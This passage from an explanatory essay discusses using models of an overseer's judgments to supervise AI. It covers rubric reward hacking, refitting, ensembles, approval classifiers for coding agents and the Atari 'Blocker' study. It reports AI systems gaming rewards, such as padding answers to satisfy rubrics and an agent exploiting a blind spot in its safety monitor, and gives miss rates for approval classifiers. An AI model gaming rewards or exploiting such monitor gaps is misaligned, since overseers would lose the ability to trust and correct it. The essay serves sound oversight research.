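A better judge only partly solves the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong training judge, using three leading models as a reference panel. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly credited to the AI that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both training judges made the same sorts of mistake, such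 as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

Yet even when the strong judge applied it, the rubric itself was still a flawed training target. After medical training, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

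Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be padded or misleading. They did not test their explanation by changing the rubrics, but it fits the results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which naming one more checklist item raised the score far more than deleting the key advice lowered it.

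### Do explicit models fail less, or only more visibly?

None of these experiments trained the same AI against both a readable formula and an opaque reward model fitted to the same judgments, so they don't directly show how the two compare. There are reasons to expect either to do better. A formula based on a short list of cues doesn't reward the AI for other features, which is why Gaebler and colleagues' formula mostly did not pass on a stereotype that ordinary reward models learned. But the AI also isn't penalised for damaging a quality that isn't on the list, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with conciseness.

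The case for greater visibility is stronger. In the invented example, the formula scores the last answer 25 points above the typical one. A developer can see at once that citations added 30 points and support took away 5. A neural reward model would output only the 25-point difference.

Breaking a score down by cue reveals a failure only if the failure affects one of the cues in the formula. If a lenient judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer half meets, the breakdown shows progress on that criterion. But if answers are getting longer and less accurate, and the formula includes neither length nor accuracy, the problem won't appear in the breakdown. Developers therefore need to track some features that the formula leaves out and have overseers read a few of the highest-scoring answers in full.

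They also need to compare answers across time. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searched training logs for signs of exploitation, without access to the judge's original scores. It compared early answers with late ones and found the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Self-praise in an answer doesn't look alarming unless one knows that hardly any answers contained it 400 steps earlier.

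### Refitting on fresh judgments

The main remedy is to collect new scores from the overseers. Suppose the overseer in the example scores 100 of the AI's padded answers, in which citations average 16 and no longer vary with support. A regression on these answers alone would give rated support a weight of about 8.4 and citations a weight of zero. Pooling them with the original 100 would give nearly the same result, with each citation worth about 0.03 points instead of 1.5. The new answers are informative because the AI's padding has broken the earlier correlation between citations and support.

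Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction of the benefit. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and refits the proxy after each, the final score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so refitting adds βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, using a gold model in place of people. The gap between the proxy's score and the gold score shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training the proxy on the pooled judgments from all rounds worked best. Restarting the language model from its original state each round also helped, because a model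 that had already overoptimised was hard to repair. Developers should therefore keep old judgments and old versions of the AI.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports the most relevant test for hard-to-supervise work, using tasks that experts can judge well but only in small quantities. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stood in for the human experts and gave each piece a written critique and a score. The proxy judge was the same model as the one being trained.

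In the version that changes only the proxy's prompt, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The expert judges a sample of the AI's current work.
2. A strong model writes several rubrics from the expert's critiques, and the developer keeps those whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. The AI trains against the proxy for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new pieces. If the scores have held up, training continues; if they have clearly fallen, the cycle starts again with new critiques.

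In the other version, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and repeated this at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a fall. They compared every method with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement from direct training each method achieved.

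| Task | Proxy | Expert judgments | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Never updated | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Stories | New rubrics | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Stories | Fine-tuned | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |
| Research plans | Never updated | Only to decide when to stop | 39% |
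| Research plans | New rubrics | About 30 times fewer than direct training | About 35% |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | 100% |

Fine-tuning recovered the whole improvement with about a tenth of the expert judgments for research plans and a third for stories. Rubrics used fewer judgments but recovered much less, and for research plans they did no better than the original proxy. Most of the rubrics' gain came before the first update. Rubrics are the easiest part of this system for people to read and edit, so their weak results are discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise an AI with a short explicit policy.

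When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest story run, the AI overoptimised against it within 200 steps after every update. Training on her written critiques without the scores worked about as well as training on both. These results suggest that an overseer's reasons are worth collecting along with her scores, because they help a proxy stay reliable when the AI's answers change.

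Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and nobody has shown that human experts would give the same results. Human experts would also need a lot of time. If criticising a story took an expert 15 minutes, 3,000 critiques would take 750 hours. In the rubric version, most of the judgments were used to compare rubrics and check for overoptimisation, since writing a rubric required only ten pieces of work and comparing a set of rubrics required 800 or more.

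Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that requires no judge. They show the AI the rubric and have it answer, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

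Another approach is to fit several models of the overseers and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random starting points. They then optimised either the lowest of the five scores or

mean score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose that four models give an answer 8 and the fifth gives it 3. The mean is 7 and the variance is 4, so with λ = .5 the answer gets 5. An answer that all five score at 6 now beats it.

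With best-of-n sampling, both rules prevented overoptimisation. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training choices. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent overoptimisation.

Tests on human preferences were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used best-of-n sampling to choose among language models' summaries of Reddit posts. When a single reward model was used to choose, a larger reward model rated the chosen summaries higher than the original model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and to 90% with one whose members also had separate initial training.

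Even the more varied ensemble did not correct errors that all its members shared. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data for a chatbot, but about half of the chatbot's answers after reinforcement learning. In the summarising task, summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking by bringing the average closer to the true reward, but shared errors remain, as they do when developers average overseers' judgments.

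Yang and colleagues get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single rubric by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak at best, compared with 21.5 without this method. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's faults before training begins.

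Uncertainty estimates for a linear captured policy have the same weakness as an ensemble. The last answer in the invented example had 26 citations, far more than any answer the overseer was likely to have rated. With 100 rated answers, the usual regression formula gives its predicted score a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 0.3 for a typical answer. But the 95% interval around the prediction of 85 still runs only from about 77 to 93, and the overseer would score the answer 50. The formula accounts for having too few ratings, but it assumes that the relationship between citations and score in the sample still holds for this answer. A developer can use a large standard error to decide that an answer needs a human reader, but not to predict the reader's score.

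## Which parts of supervision could a captured policy take over?

A captured policy can save an overseer a great deal of work by handling the cases where her decision is easy to predict and leaving her the rest. University departments have sorted applications this way since the 1970s, and AI developers now use classifiers to approve or block the actions of coding agents.

### Screening out the clear cases

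*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Dawes's finding that a statistical formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department rejected, without losing anyone the committee accepted. At that rate, if 200 people apply and the committee would reject 160, the formula could screen out 88 of them without anyone reading their files.

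To keep everyone the committee accepted, the cut-off can be no higher than the lowest score among them. Even if it is set exactly at the lowest score among n accepted applicants, and next year's applicants are similar, on average one in n + 1 of those the committee would want next year will fall below it. With 40 accepted applicants, that is about 2.4%.

Dawes tested the screen on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only people who had passed it, then added any who had failed but seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores didn't show. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants received a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

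The department later published its formula, the average Graduate Record Examination score plus 100 times the grade point average, and advised anyone with a total below 950 not to apply. (Dawes and colleagues print the cutoff as 9.50, which must be on a scale divided by 100.) Someone with an average score of 600 and a grade point average of 3.4 would have a total of 940 and could save the $25 application fee.

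The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE in admissions (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013). GRADE is a captured policy in the strict sense, because it is a logistic regression fitted to the admissions committee's decisions on 1,467 past applications. In 2013 it gave 588 new applicants scores of up to 5, which determined how closely the reviewers read each file.

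| GRADE's score | Applicants | Reviewers' task |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

A check took about a fifth as long as a full review, and reviewers who disagreed with the score then did a full review. The committee needed 0.62 full reviews per applicant, down from 2.06 two years earlier. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549. These figures leave out 150 unnecessary reviews by committee members who ignored the instructions. At 20 minutes each, they would raise the total to 195 hours, still about 64% less than 549.

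GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes, but only about a tenth of the admitted ones. A model of a human overseer may be just as lopsided, so a developer should set the cut-off for passing answers separately from the cut-off for blocking them.

### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a review costs and what it prevents. Suppose that a review costs c, that wrongly passing a bad case costs L, and that the reviewer catches a share h of the bad cases she sees. If a case has a probability p of being bad, reviewing it prevents an average loss of p × h × L. The review is worth its cost if

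p > c / (h × L)

If a review costs $1, missing a bad case costs $1,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of bad cases, she should read any case with more than a 1 in 800 chance of being bad. If missing a bad case costs $1 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 800,000. No model fitted to a few thousand judgments can estimate such small probabilities, so people should read every case with stakes that high, whatever score the model gives it.

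A captured policy also estimates the chance that the overseer would reject a case. If she is biased, this differs from the chance that the case is bad. The estimate is unreliable for cases unlike those used to fit the policy. One simple safeguard is to have people review any case with a cue value outside the range in the fitting data. The Texas department did something similar by telling reviewers to watch for unusual home institutions and for letters whose text the software could not extract.

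### Learning when a person would intervene

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, applied this idea to AI agents that were still learning to play three Atari games by trial and error. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these interventions and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours.

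The researchers started with a low threshold, which blocked many harmless actions, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying that level, so it had a strong incentive to find whatever the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames, the agent found that the Blocker did not stop it from being killed if it waited in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels on the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The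 overseer's labelling mistakes had evidently caused much of the problem. Deaths were now 50 times rarer than with no oversight, but they still happened.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds (a little over four hours). But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days of continuous watching. The better an AI behaves, the longer an overseer has to watch it before anyone can model what she would stop. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which serves the same purpose as the constructed cases that reveal an overseer's vetoes.

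### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Until recently, they usually asked the user's permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, now sends most permission requests to a classifier instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of the requests.

Anthropic tested how carefully people read permission requests by having an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

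The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care when a mistake could harm their own work. Evidence from real use also favors the classifier but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose between the two modes themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

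Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version that show how much a threshold changes the workload. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage that re-examined the flagged actions, the system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous and every flagged action went to a person, that person would review about 858 actions with the first filter alone and about 48 with both stages.

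| Method | Harmless actions sent to a person | Dangerous actions sent to a person | Dangerous actions passed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything | 9,990 | 10 | 0 |
| First filter only | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Using only the first filter adds about 810 reviews and brings 1.04 more dangerous actions to a person's attention. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is worse than doing about 780 extra reviews, even if the person catches every dangerous action she is sent. The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

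A person who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands would stop about one of the 8.3 that both stages send her and approve the other seven. Anthropic avoids this problem by returning a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

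OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for its agent, Codex, in which a second agent decides whether to approve requests to act outside the restricted area where Codex normally works. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the second agent approves around 99% of requests. These figures don't measure whether it blocks dangerous requests, so OpenAI tested safety separately, partly on synthetic cases because its own staff's use of Codex produces too few dangerous ones.

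Anthropic's classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, including more than twenty rules about what to block, and it was not fitted to users' approvals. A policy captured from users' everyday approvals would have been much worse, because if people approve 86% of dangerous commands, a model that predicts their most likely decision will approve nearly all of them. Developers who want to automate approvals should fit the model to decisions that overseers made in short sessions while paying attention.

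People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans more often need changing, which must explain part of the difference, but an overseer's time may still be better spent on a few decisions about what an agent should do than on hundreds about how to do it.

### Dividing cases between human and AI raters

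Human and AI raters can judge cases separately, rather than people judging only the cases the model is unsure about. The developer then combines their judgments using a signal that predicts which rater is more reliable on each case, such as the AI rater's confidence. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this hybridization.

An invented example shows how splitting cases between an AI rater and people can be more accurate than using either alone. Suppose the AI rater is confident on 70% of cases, and is right on 95% of those while people are right on 85%. On the remaining 30%, the AI is right 60% of the time and people 80%. Across all cases, the AI alone would be right 84.5% of the time and people alone 83.5%. Using the AI's rating where it is confident and a person's elsewhere raises accuracy to 90.5%, and people rate only 30% of the cases.

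The gain depends on how well the AI rater's confidence predicts its accuracy. If the rater is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, no person will see those answers. So the developer also needs people to rate a random sample of the confident cases, and needs to know the right answer for some of them.

A captured policy can reduce the number of cases an overseer judges, but people still have to judge some cases to check that the policy is accurate. Bridgers and colleagues made a similar argument when a reader of the proposal objected that human review might become unnecessary, since a committee doesn't need to meet if an AI can accurately predict its decisions. They replied that checking the predictions takes human judgment, and that people would have to keep checking because values change.

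### A lapse or a broken leg?

A captured policy can also check the overseer. If she gives an answer 40 points when the policy predicts 75, she has either made a mistake or seen something the policy leaves out.

Paul Meehl gave the classic example of the second possibility in his 1954 book. A formula predicts with a probability of .90 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula in this case, even though leaving broken legs out of the formula was right because they are too rare to show up in the data. An overseer might likewise reject an accurate, well-sourced answer because it reveals a private person's address.

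To separate lapses from broken legs, the developer can show the overseer the case again some days later, without her first score or the model's prediction. Her second score will probably be closer to her usual policy even if she had a good reason for the first. The share of a departure that should recur, on average, is

(retest reliability − Rₛ²) / (1 − Rₛ²)

where Rₛ is her consistency. With the average retest reliability of .78 and a consistency of .80, this is (.78 − .64) / (1 − .64), or about .39. A departure of 35 points would shrink to about 14 on average. If her second score is close to 75, the first was probably a lapse. If it is close to 40 again, she probably has a reason, and the developer should ask what it is.

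A person's reason for overruling a formula can be stable and still be bad, and people who are allowed to overrule one tend to find too many exceptions. In a study that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants had to work out which candidate had won a baseball award. They were taught a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, but on average they did worse than if they had always followed it. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often.

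Later syntheses found that experts often know something valid that a linear model leaves out, so Dawes and colleagues go too far in concluding that whatever clinicians add to such a model is unrelated to accuracy. But their conclusion still supports asking an overseer who overrules the policy for more than a feeling that the case is special. The overseer should name a fact that the policy leaves out, and another overseer should agree that the fact would decide the case. If the same fact keeps coming up, the developer should code it as a cue.

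Fairness is another reason to look for the same fact in other cases. Dawes pointed out that admitting a low-scoring applicant for a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have an equal talent that nobody looked for. The same is true whenever overseers can choose only a limited number of answers or projects.

Checking overseers against their own policies can't detect a bias that the policies share. Overseers who know that departures from their policy get a second reading may also start giving the score they think the policy would give. Developers can reduce that pressure by including some judgments that match the policy in the second reading and by not counting departures against anyone.

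### Old standards, lost skill and responsibility

The University of Texas stopped using GRADE after seven years. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that the system should never have existed. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, said it had preserved whatever bias the committee had in 2013. The university said the system had become too hard to maintain. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, the department instead cited the potential for such systems to encode bias.

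Decades earlier, Dawes and colleagues had answered the objection that formulas are rigid. Analysts can update a formula systematically, whereas few clinicians keep records that would show them when to change their minds. An analyst who suspects that standards have changed can add a yes-or-no cue for whether a judgment came after a certain date, and test whether the other cues' weights differ between the two periods.

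That test needs new judgments that the model hasn't influenced, and overseers tend to stop producing them once a model screens their cases. A reviewer who checked a GRADE score and agreed with it didn't have to enter her own, and Waters and Miikkulainen treated the model's score as hers when they compared the two. Refitting the model to such scores would largely fit it to its own output. Rolston also doubted that a reviewer who has seen the score can judge a file independently. Having overseers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's score would address both problems.

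Overseers might also lose their skill if a model handles the ordinary cases. Those who see only difficult cases may forget what a typical one looks like, and would then struggle to take over if the model failed. The published accounts of GRADE and Claude Code's auto mode don't measure whether this happens. But the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that routine work alone doesn't preserve skill. Judges seldom improve unless they learn how the cues relate to the right answer, so regular practice on cases with known answers, including a few dangerous ones, would probably help overseers more than hundreds of easy approvals. It would also show the developer how many bad cases they catch, which is the h in the threshold formula.

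Responsibility can become unclear when a person formally makes a decision that a model has largely settled. The university insisted that GRADE never admitted or rejected anyone, because at least one faculty member evaluated every applicant. That assurance means little if the faculty member just accepts the score. People can also defer to another person's judgment in this way. Dawes and colleagues describe 743 decisions by the Pennsylvania parole board, which followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers' ratings hardly predicted how the parolees behaved; the highest correlation was .06.

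With a captured policy, a developer can at least record who chose the cues, who set the threshold and who checks the results. Those people should answer for the cases that the model passes without review. An overseer should answer only for cases that she had the time and information to judge, or she will take the blame for decisions she could not really have changed.

Some people will distrust a formula however well it performs. Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on the basis of "mere numbers", without an interview, and ask how it could tell what she was like. Dawes thought the university couldn't tell, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better with the same test scores.

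Dawes was right that people judge a formula's errors more harshly than their own, which are scattered and easy to forget. But people have a better reason to distrust a formula that supervises AI than they had in his examples. If the formula misses a dangerous action, it will miss it every time, while a tired overseer who misses it once may catch the next one like it. An AI rewarded for getting past the formula may then learn to repeat the action.
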